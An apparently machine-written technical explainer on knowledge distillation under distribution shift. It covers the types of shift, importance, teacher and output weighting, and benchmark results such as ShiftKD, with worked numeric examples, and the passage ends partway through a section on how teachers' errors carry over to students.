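# Distribution shift in distilled models and context-adaptive weighting as a defence

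## What changes between training and deployment, and what can weights correct?

Knowledge distillation trains a small machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger model or a group of models, the teacher. Engineers use it when the large model is too slow or too expensive to run on a phone, in a car or for millions of users at once. The student learns from a finite set of training inputs. Once deployed, it may receive different kinds of inputs, or the same kinds in different proportions. Such a mismatch is called distribution shift. One family of remedies gives some training examples, teachers or outputs more weight than others, ideally according to the conditions of use. Whether this can work depends on what has changed.

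### How distillation works

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version with a temperature $T$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher $T$ flattens, or softens, the distribution. Suppose that for a photograph of a BMW the teacher's logits are 6 for "car", 2 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot". At $T=1$ the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At $T=4$ they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The wrong answers are in the same order at both temperatures, but at $T=1$ their probabilities are too small to affect the training much. Hinton and colleagues, whose example this adapts, argued that these relative probabilities, which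 the label "car" alone does not provide, reveal a good deal about how the large model generalises.

During training the teacher's parameters stay fixed. The teacher computes softened probabilities for each training input, the student computes its own at the same temperature, and an optimiser adjusts the student to reduce a loss that mixes imitation of the teacher with fidelity to the true labels. With its symbols slightly simplified, the form in *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning* (2025) is

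$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, s(x;1)\big) + \lambda\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(t(x;T)\,\|\,s(x;T)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its true label, and $t(x;T)$ and $s(x;T)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$. The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the true label at $T=1$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is $\sum_i t_i \log(t_i/s_i)$, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on imitating the teacher. The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly steady as the temperature rises. The gradient of the KL term with respect to a student logit is $(s_i - t_i)/T$, and at high temperatures the difference $s_i - t_i$ also shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, so without the factor, raising the temperature would give the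 labels more influence on training.

Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the labels than on the teacher. Current practice looks similar. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026), a paper on grading an eye disease, puts 30% of the weight on the labels and 70% on the teacher. Notation varies between papers. The retinopathy paper uses $\alpha$ for the weight on the labels, while *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of distillation under distribution shift, uses it for the weight on the teacher.

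Distillation can greatly reduce a small network's errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors, while a smaller one trained on the labels alone, without regularisation, made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft probabilities at a temperature of 20.

### Four kinds of shift

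The probability $p(x,y)$ of input $x$ occurring with label $y$ can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y|x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x|y)$. Most definitions of shift specify which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes but $p(y|x)$ does not. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-light controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. As traffic grows, queues that were rare in the training data become common. This is covariate shift as long as the right response to a given queue has not changed.

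Label shift is a change in the class frequencies $p(y)$ while $p(x|y)$ stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) uses the standard example of a disease outbreak. Each disease still produces the same symptoms, but one disease is now far more common. This changes $p(y|x)$, because the same cough is now more likely to come from the epidemic disease.

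In subpopulation shift, the training and target data contain the same groups in different proportions. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents the training distribution as $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the target distribution as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, includes a model that classifies land use from satellite images. The model classified 55.3% of images from the Americas correctly, but only 32.8% of those from Africa. A customer who mostly needs African images classified will get accuracy near the lower figure, even though the images themselves have not changed.

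Correlation shift is a change in how the label correlates with features that don't determine it. In chest X-rays, for example, the scanning position or even the text font on the image can correlate with the diagnosis in one collection but not in another, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates the input features that determine the label, $y$, from the rest, $z$. It defines correlation shift as the extent to which $p(y|z)$ differs between training and test, over values of $z$ that occur in both. In its example, Colored MNIST, the digits are red or green, and colour strongly predicts the label in training, but the correlation flips at test time.

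These categories overlap. If the groups are the classes, subpopulation shift is label shift. If each group is a pair, such as a particular diagnosis with a particular font, correlation shift is a kind of subpopulation shift, provided that every pair occurs somewhere in training. Whether correlation shift changes $p(y|x)$, as Zhang and colleagues say it does, depends on the data. If the shape of a digit fully determines the label, $p(y|x)$ for the whole image stays the same and only the mixture of shapes and colours changes. If the shape leaves some doubt, the colour carried information about the label before the shift, so $p(y|x)$ does change.

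Terminology also varies between papers. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. These synonyms are harmless, but the traffic paper defines label shift as a change in $p(y)$ with $p(y|x)$ unchanged. That can only happen if $p(x)$ has changed, so it is covariate shift and calls for different weights from label shift as usually defined.

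For distillation, the most important ambiguity in the term "covariate shift" is whether it covers groups that are missing from training altogether. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) trains student models to tell men from women using photographs of young blond women and old men who are not blond, then tests them on all eight combinations of age, hair colour and sex. The paper calls this difference covariate shift, which fits the formula because $p(x)$ has changed and $p(y|x)$ has not. Yang and colleagues would call it "attribute generalization". Koh and colleagues use "domain generalization" when all the test domains are new. Ye and colleagues use "diversity shift" for features that occur in only one of the two distributions, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes this as a generalisation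 of covariate shift. Weights can help with groups that were rare in training but not with groups that were absent, so a reader needs to know which kind a method "for covariate shift" addresses.

### The importance-weighting identity

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be the student's loss on one example. What matters in the end is its average over deployment, and a single algebraic step turns that into an average over the training distribution:

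$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\ell(x,y)] = \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{deploy}}(x,y)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x,y)\,\ell(x,y)]$$

(For continuous inputs, the sum over $x$ is an integral.) The ratio $w = p_{\text{deploy}}/p_{\text{train}}$ is the importance weight. Under covariate shift, $p(y|x)$ cancels, leaving $w = p_{\text{deploy}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ (Kimura and Hino, 2024, *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*). Under label shift, $p(x|y)$ cancels instead, so the weight depends only on $y$. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) applies the same simplification to regression, where $y$ is continuous. For groups that do not overlap, the weight is $\beta_g/\alpha_g$.

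The division in this identity makes sense only if $p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ is positive wherever $p_{\text{deploy}}(x,y)$ is, that is, only if training covers every deployment case. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that otherwise the weighted training loss is strictly lower than the true deployment loss for every classifier, provided that the loss is always positive, because it leaves out the uncovered cases. The paper illustrates this with points in a two-by-two grid of squares, where the training data come from the left-hand squares and the test data from all four. The weighted classifier does well on the right-hand squares in one arrangement of the two classes and fails completely in another. This difference comes from how the classifier happens to extrapolate, not from the weights.

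Distillation can sometimes work even when the condition is not met. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data on which they trained a student. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. They then raised the student's bias towards the class "3" by 3.5, a value chosen to give the best test result, and the errors fell to 109, 14 of them on threes. Weighting the true labels could not have done this, since there were no threes to weight. But the teacher had trained on threes, and its soft probabilities for images of other digits still indicated which of them resembled a 3.

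### An example: emergencies

A small calculation shows the identity at work. The figures come from Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation*, a theoretical paper on weighting schemes. Emergencies make up 5% of a model's training data and 60% of its inputs in deployment. The weights are

$$w_{\text{emergency}} = \frac{0.60}{0.05} = 12, \qquad w_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{0.40}{0.95} \approx 0.42$$

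Among 1,000 training examples, the 50 emergencies now count as 600 and the 950 ordinary cases as 400. The total is unchanged.

In an invented comparison, student A errs on 2% of ordinary cases and 30% of emergencies, while student B errs on 6% and 12%. A has the lower error rate on the training mixture, 3.4% against 6.3%, but on the deployment mixture it errs on 18.8% of inputs and B on 9.6%. Unweighted training would favour A, whereas weighted training would favour B without using any examples from deployment. The weighted result would depend heavily on those 50 emergencies, however, because large ratios make a predictor overly sensitive to a few data points, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017).

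Whether this example is label shift or subpopulation shift depends on the task. If the model has to decide whether a call is an emergency, then "emergency" is the label, and the example is label shift as long as emergency calls sound the way they did in training. If the model has to do something else, such as transcribe the call or choose a department, then "emergency" describes the input's context, and the example is subpopulation shift. The weights are 12 and 0.42 in both cases. Both readings assume that the emergencies are of the same kind as in training. If the training set contained kitchen fires and the deployment calls are about floods, a weight of 12 on kitchen fires helps very little.

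Under label shift, example weights change how much a distilled student's mismatch with its teacher matters at each input, but they don't correct the teacher's outdated probabilities. For example, a well-calibrated teacher trained on the old mixture might give an ambiguous call a 20% chance of being an emergency, when Bayes' rule puts that chance at about 88% under the new frequencies. Weighting the call more heavily makes the student match the 20% more closely. Only the part of the loss that uses true labels moves the student towards the new frequencies, and it is usually the smaller part. Covariate shift avoids this problem because $p(y|x)$ stays the same, so a teacher that was right about an input remains right about it. Popp and colleagues assume such a teacher, one that approximates the true conditional probabilities on both training and test data.

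### Where weights can act

The trap is a reason to consider applying weights to something other than the training examples. They can also be applied to the teachers or to the outputs of the trained student, and each of the three options requires different knowledge about deployment.

Weights on examples or groups multiply each example's loss, so that training minimises $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i)$. This applies the identity directly and requires the deployment proportions, or an estimate of them, before training begins. For covariate shift, the usual method is to estimate the density ratio from a sample of unlabelled deployment inputs. Unlabelled inputs can also suffice for label shift. As Sipka and colleagues explain, the rate at which a classifier answers $i$ when the truth is $k$ does not depend on the class frequencies, so one can infer the class frequencies in deployment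 from the classifier's answers there.

Often nobody knows the deployment proportions in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) then tries to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group by repeatedly raising the weight of groups with high loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted it to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The method requires a group label for every training example, but not the deployment proportions or the group of an input at test time.

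With several teachers, weights can instead determine which teachers' probabilities the student should match. The target becomes $\sum_k a_k(x,c)\,t_k(x)$, where $t_k$ is the $k$-th teacher, $c$ is the recorded or inferred context, and the weights $a_k$ sum to one for each input. Plain averaging sets every $a_k$ to $1/K$ for $K$ teachers. Context-adaptive weighting might give a specialist in emergencies 0.9 on emergency inputs and 0.1 elsewhere. The designer has to know which teacher is reliable in which context, and that the ranking will still hold in deployment, but doesn't need to know how common each context is. Teacher weights are a poor substitute for importance weights because giving the specialist 0.9 improves the student's targets for emergencies, but emergencies are still 5% of its training examples.

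Weights on outputs are applied last, after training. They multiply the student's probability for each class by $p_{\text{deploy}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. This correction suits label shift and needs only the old and new class frequencies. The change of bias in the experiment with the missing threes was a rough version of it, since adding 3.5 to a logit multiplies the odds of that class against any other by about 33. A dispatch centre that learns of an outbreak can change the factors within the hour, whereas retraining, as Sipka and colleagues point out, has to start again with every new set of frequencies.

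### Average and worst-group accuracy

How well these corrections work depends on how accuracy is measured. If $A_g$ is a student's accuracy on group $g$ and $\pi_g$ is that group's share of the test set, average accuracy is $\sum_g \pi_g A_g$ and worst-group accuracy is $\min_g A_g$. Student A from the emergency example averages 96.6% on the training mixture and 81.2% in deployment, but its worst-group accuracy is 70% on both.

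Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely on ordinary benchmarks. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. For hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which about 1% of the data are blond men, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

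Worst-group accuracy is useful when the deployment proportions are unknown, because the average accuracy over any mixture of groups is at least as high as the accuracy on the worst of them. It is therefore a lower bound under every subpopulation shift among those groups. The bound is no longer guaranteed if the inputs within a group change or a new group appears. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and worst-class precision. A class's precision is the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-class precision is the lowest such share across classes. In the emergency example, a student that flags more of the doubtful calls will catch more real emergencies but will also send out more ambulances unnecessarily.

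## How do distilled models perform when the data shift?

Distillation usually makes a small model somewhat more accurate on shifted data than training on labels alone would. However, the student generally remains less accurate than its teacher, and the gain varies greatly with the student's architecture and the kind of shift. This is partly because a better teacher corrects only one of two sources of error.

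### The two parts of the error gap

Popp and colleagues consider a student $s$ that trains only on its teacher's probabilities. Training minimises $\hat D(s)$, the average cross-entropy between teacher and student over the training inputs. What matters in use is $R_{\text{deploy}}(s)$, the expected loss against the true labels in deployment. If $R_{\text{train}}(s)$ is the same expected loss on the training distribution, the gap splits into two parts:

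$$R_{\text{deploy}}(s) - \hat D(s) = \underbrace{R_{\text{deploy}}(s) - R_{\text{train}}(s)}_{\Omega} + \underbrace{R_{\text{train}}(s) - \hat D(s)}_{\Psi}$$

The term $\Psi$ depends on how well the teacher's probabilities stand in for the true ones on the training distribution. Let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability of label $k$ for input $x$, and suppose that the training set is large enough to ignore sampling error. Then

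$$\Psi = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_k \big(p_k(x) - t_k(x)\big)\big(-\log s_k(x)\big)\Big]$$

which is zero if the teacher is right about the probabilities at every training input. Much of the theory of distillation concerns this term. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) bounds the student's error by the mean squared difference between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, and *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) finds that teachers with better probabilities reduce the variance of the student's training. The best teacher in this sense need not be the most accurate one, as *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) points out, since a model can often pick the right class while being badly overconfident.

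The teacher does not appear in $\Omega$. Suppose that every woman in the training photographs is blond and no man is. Student A tells men from women by the face and student B by the hair, and both give the right answer a probability of 95% on every training photograph. Their distillation losses are identical, whatever the teacher. Suppose also that half the photographs in deployment show dark-haired women or blond men. A's loss stays at $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$. B gives the right answer a probability of only 5% on that half, where its loss is about 3.00, so its average loss is 1.52 and $\Omega$ is 1.47. A perfect teacher would bring $\Psi$ to zero but leave B's $\Omega$ at 1.47, because the training set contains no dark-haired women for the teacher to classify correctly.

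A better teacher can still reduce $\Omega$ indirectly, because its probabilities influence which student the training produces. In Popp and colleagues' experiments, a better teacher helped the student on one dataset but not on another. In BAR, a set of photographs of six sports, the test photographs come from different places than the training photographs. A student whose teacher had a test accuracy of 95.7% got 37.7% right. With a teacher at 59.6%, the student got 36.7%, and the same network trained on labels alone got 38.4%. The standard deviations between runs were 1.7 to 3.6 points, so these three students are indistinguishable. The better teacher helped on the earlier task of telling men from women (CelebA-HQ). The weaker teacher had a worst-group accuracy of 75.7% and its student 38.4%, while the better teacher had 91.9% and its student 53.4%. The better student was still almost 40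 points behind its teacher.

### The ShiftKD benchmark

ShiftKD, by Zhang and colleagues, is the broadest test of distillation under shift. It compares 16 distillation methods along with data augmentations, rules for discarding training examples and choices of optimiser, more than 30 techniques in all. In the main experiments, the teacher is a ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters and the student is a ResNet-18 with about 11 million. Both are convolutional image classifiers. The study selects models using validation data from the training domains only, which is realistic because engineers rarely have labelled data from the conditions in which the student will be used.

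Three of the five datasets test the student on an image style absent from training. PACS has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, OfficeHome has four styles and 65 classes, and DomainNet has six styles and 345 classes. The other two, CelebA-Blond and ColorMNIST, involve correlation shift. In CelebA-Blond, hair colour is correlated with gender in training but not in the test, and ColorMNIST consists of the coloured digits described earlier. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

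| | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet | CelebA-Blond | ColorMNIST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher | 82.6 | 70.7 | 38.8 | 84.7 | 11.9 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-18 without a teacher | 76.0 | 63.5 | 34.4 | 83.9 | 11.0 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-18 with plain distillation | 81.1 | 65.4 | 37.5 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 56.3 |

Plain distillation therefore closes about five eighths of the gap between the small model and the teacher. The distilled student had a higher average than the same network trained without a teacher on all five datasets. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) summarises the benchmark as showing substantial degradation throughout, but that degradation reflects how difficult the shifts are.

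All three models fail completely on ColorMNIST, which is not visible in the average. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. With two classes, guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a classifier that used only colour would get 10%. The models are evidently classifying by colour. The student's gain of 1.9 points is not much larger than the variation between runs and isn't evidence of robustness.

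The gain of 5.1 points on PACS, which accounts for two fifths of the average improvement, also depends on the student. Zhang and colleagues repeated the PACS experiment with five other small networks. Distillation changed their average accuracy by between −0.7 and +2.2 points, with a mean of 0.6. One of them, the 0.7-million-parameter WRN-16-2, lost 7.1 points on sketches, the style on which ResNet-18 gained most. Other small networks are therefore likely to gain less than the headline figure.

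More complex forms of distillation did not help on average. Thirteen of the 15 alternatives scored below plain distillation and two tied with it, though several were within 0.2 points. Three, including Fitnet, which makes the student match the teacher's intermediate features, did worse than no distillation. Fitnet also had the best result on CelebA-Blond, 85.8%, and the worst on DomainNet, 23.9%, so a method's performance on one shift does not reliably predict its performance on another. In an experiment on PACS, the effect of matching features depended on which layers were matched. Plain distillation scored 81.1%. Adding a term for matching the teacher's first, second or third block of layers lowered this to between 71.7% and 75.7%, while matching the last block raised it to 82.1%. Matching early layers may reduce accuracy because they respond to textures and edges, which differ between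 a photograph and a sketch of the same dog.

### Separating distillation from small size

A student's deficit relative to its teacher is not a measure of the harm done by distillation, because a small model trained without a teacher usually has a deficit too. If $A_T$, $A_S$ and $A_D$ are the accuracies of the teacher, the small model trained on labels and the same small model after distillation, then

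$$A_T - A_D = (A_T - A_S) - (A_D - A_S)$$

The first bracket is the performance lost by using the smaller network, and the second is the effect of distillation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On-Device Domain Generalization*, made this comparison for networks small enough for phones and microcontrollers. Their main benchmark, DOSCO-2k, consists of seven image datasets. An automatic procedure groups the images by visual context, such as background or viewpoint, and assigns different contexts to training and test. The teacher was again a ResNet-50, but the student, MobileNetV3-Small, had only 1.5 million parameters. They also tested smaller networks on voice commands from speakers who were not in the training data.

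| Test data | Teacher | Small, no teacher | Small, distilled | Cost of smaller network | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShiftKD, five datasets | 57.8 | 53.8 | 56.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| DOSCO-2k | 60.2 | 42.9 | 47.4 | 17.3 | 4.5 |
| PACS (Zhou and colleagues) | 82.1 | 72.3 | 73.6 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| OfficeHome (Zhou and colleagues) | 64.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Voice commands | 91.0 | 56.3 | 64.8 | 34.7 | 8.5 |

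Distillation helps in every row, and the remaining deficit comes from the smaller network. Zhou and colleagues note that the gap between teacher and student is wider on shifted data than on unshifted data. The gap between the large and small networks on DOSCO-2k followed the same pattern before distillation, at 13.4 points on unshifted data and 17.3 on shifted data, so the wider gap is not in itself evidence of a flaw in distillation.

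Parameter count is only one measure of a model's size. MCUNet, a network designed for microcontrollers, has half as many parameters as MobileNetV3-Small but performs more than twice as many operations per image. Without a teacher, it scored 46.4% on the shifted data, 3.5 points more than MobileNetV3-Small. On this benchmark, changing the architecture helped nearly as much as adding a teacher.

### Robust teachers and larger teachers

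A student may inherit its teacher's reliance on colour or style, so Zhang and colleagues tried teachers trained by invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training domain. The student of the IRM teacher scored 64.9% on OfficeHome and 11.4% on ColorMNIST, against 64.8% and 10.3% for the student of an ordinary teacher. Adding the IRM penalty to the student's own loss made no appreciable difference.

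Zhang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's robustness limits the student's. Their experiment is a weak test of this because the IRM teachers were barely more robust than the ordinary ones, scoring 26.6% against 23.8% on ColorMNIST, where guessing gives 50%, and 70.3% against 70.2% on OfficeHome. The BAR result is more informative because the teacher was robust and its student still did no better than one trained on labels alone. A robust teacher is not enough when the student can fit the training images using the shortcut.

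Larger teachers have a similarly mixed record. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 teacher with the more powerful ResNeXt-50×4, the teacher's accuracy on PACS rose slightly, from 82.6% to 83.3%, but the plainly distilled student's fell from 81.1% to 78.8%. On CelebA-Blond, the student improved by about a point, to 85.6%, and surpassed its teacher. *Simple yet Effective Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation from Vision-Language Models via Dual-Head Optimization* (2025) also reports mixed results for CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images. Students of a medium-sized CLIP model performed better on shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, than students of a larger model, even though the larger model was itself more robust on some of those versions. The paper's explanation is that the student and the medium-sized teacher had been trained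 on similar data.

For the failures in their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation from information theory. Let $I(S;Y)$ be the mutual information between the student's output $S$ and the label $Y$, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With $T$ for the teacher's output, the chain rule gives

$$I(S;Y) = I(S;T) + I(S;Y\,|\,T) - I(S;T\,|\,Y)$$

Distillation increases $I(S;T)$, the agreement between student and teacher. Part of this agreement is what the two share beyond the label, such as sensitivity to colour or style, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this part grows under shift and cancels the benefit. Their account is reasonable for a change in style but fits reversed correlations less well, because mutual information does not depend on whether the answers are right. With two equally common classes, a student that is right 10% of the time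 has the same mutual information with the label as one that is right 90% of the time, about 0.53 bits, because reversing all of one student's answers would turn it into the other.

### Augmentation and the optimiser

Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, can act on $\Omega$ by widening the range of inputs the student sees. In ShiftKD the gains were small. The best methods, AutoAugment and RandAugment, which apply random sequences of standard alterations, raised the five-dataset average from 56.3% to 57.3%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 56.5%, and Gaussian noise lowered the average to 45.0%. Popp and colleagues saw much larger gains on BAR, where combining stronger cropping, flips and AutoAugment raised the distilled student from 37.7% to 61.7%. They had only 100 training images per class, so each altered copy probably added more.

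Zhou and colleagues also had the teacher supply probabilities for heavily distorted images, as well as for the originals. This raised accuracy on DOSCO-2k from 47.4% to 50.5%. Using the distorted images only in the part of the loss that depends on the true labels gave 48.7%, so most of the gain came from the teacher's probabilities. Too much distortion reduced accuracy, which was 48.3%, 46.9% and 40.5% when they cut images into 4, 16 or 64 pieces and shuffled them. Using images from unrelated datasets gave lower accuracy than plain distillation. A teacher's probabilities are less useful on inputs far from anything in its own training, and *Beyond Dark Knowledge* observes that earlier work on distillation under shift had mostly not examined this problem.

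Discarding training images did not help much either. Zhang and colleagues kept 75% of the examples and retained over 95% of the original performance, but the averages fell slightly, and random selection did better than two methods that score each example's importance. Discarding examples raised accuracy on ColorMNIST to between 14.0% and 14.7%, still far below random guessing.

The choice of optimiser made a much larger difference. On PACS, the student reached 81.1% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 61.6% with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Without pre-training on ImageNet, accuracy was 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Adam converged to sharp minima of the loss, where a small change in the data causes a large change in the error. They held all other variables constant. If these included the learning rate, the comparison is biased against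 Adam, which normally needs a much lower one than SGD. The result is a reason to test the optimiser on one's own task rather than to avoid Adam in general.

### Why validation calibration is a poor guide

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the predictions to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and confidence:

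$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that students with higher accuracy tended to have lower ECE. It would be useful if ECE on validation data also predicted accuracy after the shift, since engineers can measure it before deployment. That correlation turned out to be weak.

ColorMNIST shows how this can happen. If the two training domains are equally large, colour matches the label in 85% of the validation images. A student that classifies by colour with 85% confidence has an ECE of zero there. In the test domain it is still 85% confident but only 10% of its answers are right, so its ECE is 75 points. Another student that classified by shape could be just as well calibrated on the validation images and far more accurate on the test images. Calibration on the training domains,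 where the colour rule still works, therefore does not show which rule a student has learned. Validation accuracy does not show this either, and would even favour the student that uses colour if the shapes were harder to read.

### Other recent evaluations of compressed vision models

Recent studies of CLIP and other vision transformers found that distillation can help under shift. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) tested models on masking, noise and blur more severe than in training. Both the distilled model and one trained on labels lost accuracy as the distortion grew, but the distilled model remained more accurate. *CLIP-RD* (2026) makes the student match relations between the teacher's representations of images and text. On shifted versions of ImageNet, it scored 1.1 to 2.0 points higher than a simpler method of distilling CLIP. This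 result favours complex methods more than ShiftKD's results did, but it compares CLIP-RD with only one alternative.

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) notes that testing with noise and blur also does not show whether a model relies on shortcuts. A student that recognises cows by the grass around them may still do so in quite blurry images, but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

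Other ways of shrinking a model modify the trained network instead of training a new one, and their effects vary just as much. According to *Recti-Q* (2026), quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, can preserve accuracy on clean images while reducing it under shift. But Da Silva and dos Santos Neto (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, found that some combinations of quantisation, pruning and weight clustering preserved or improved accuracy on corrupted images.

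*When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compared methods that speed up CLIP by discarding half the patches it divides an image into. The worst method, which uses the text prompt to choose which patches to keep, reduced worst-group accuracy by an average of 36.7% of its original value across eight datasets. Small or fast models can have different weaknesses under shift, so each compression method needs its own test.

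### Which classes and groups change

Under label shift, a student's accuracy in deployment is the average of its accuracies on each class, weighted by the new class frequencies. Studies that report accuracy by class are therefore relevant to label shift even when their test data are unshifted.

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, trained five teachers, five distilled students and five small models without a teacher for each setting. They divided each class's accuracy by the overall accuracy and tested whether this ratio differed significantly between models. On ImageNet, they distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18. At a temperature of 2, the distilled student differed from the undistilled model on 77 of the 1,000 classes and from the teacher on 314. At a temperature of 10, it differed from the undistilled model on 408 classes and from the teacher on only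 86. The softer targets at the higher temperature thus moved the student's relative class accuracies away from those of the undistilled model and towards the teacher's, while overall accuracy changed by only about two points, from 68.9% to 70.8%.

The smallest of these counts need some caution because the test treats each class separately at the 5% level, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would appear to change by chance. The count of 77 is not far above that, while 408 clearly is. A significant change can also be a gain in accuracy. Some classes do lose accuracy, however, even when the average improves. *Teacher's pet* (2021) reports that distillation lowered accuracy on ImageNet's ten worst classes by about three points.

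Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that distillation mostly improved results across demographic groups. One of their measures is the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate. Under subpopulation shift, such as a change in the proportion of young people among smiling faces, a smile detector's true positive rate can change by at most the gap in that rate between the groups. For a ResNet-18 that detects smiles in CelebA, the equalised odds difference between younger and older people was 6.1 points without a teacher and 5.0 with distillation at a temperature of 10. For a text classifier that detects hateful or offensive posts, the difference by gender fell from 4.8 to 1.3 points at a temperature of 9, below the teacher's 1.6. The improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities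 are nearly uniform.

The results are less favourable where the group is itself a shortcut to the label. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) compared teachers, distilled students and undistilled models of the students' size on Waterbirds, CelebA and two language tasks, using ordinary training and eight methods meant to reduce reliance on misleading features. On the harder tests (the worst group for images and specially constructed examples for text), students were on average 7.3 points behind their teachers, while the distilled and undistilled small models differed by only 0.7 points. Most of the gap between students and teachers therefore comes from the smaller network, as it did for Zhou and colleagues.

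Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe distilled models as more biased, because distillation widened the gap between accuracy on ordinary tests and accuracy on harder ones. On average, the gap widened mainly because ordinary accuracy rose while accuracy on the harder tests barely changed, so the students were no worse in absolute terms. Some image models did get worse, however. On the worst group, a student of the smallest size distilled from a teacher of the second-largest size scored 7.5 points lower than the same small model without distillation.

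*Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (2023) found that the student tended to perform worst on the same group as its teacher, even when another group had fewer effective training examples after weighting.

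## How can a student's training be weighted by class or group?

If a student tends to fail where its teacher fails, training can rely less on the teacher for those classes or groups, or give them more weight in the student's loss. Both methods have raised accuracy on the worst classes or groups in experiments, though often by less than the headline comparisons suggest, and sometimes while greatly reducing average accuracy.

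### How a teacher's errors carry over

*Teacher's pet* reported that accuracy on ImageNet's worst classes fell even in self-distillation, where teacher and student have the same architecture. A self-distilled ResNet-34 was 0.4 points more accurate on average than the same network trained on labels, but 2.6 points less accurate on the ten worst classes. Accuracy on the ten worst classes also fell in five other pairings of teacher and student, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

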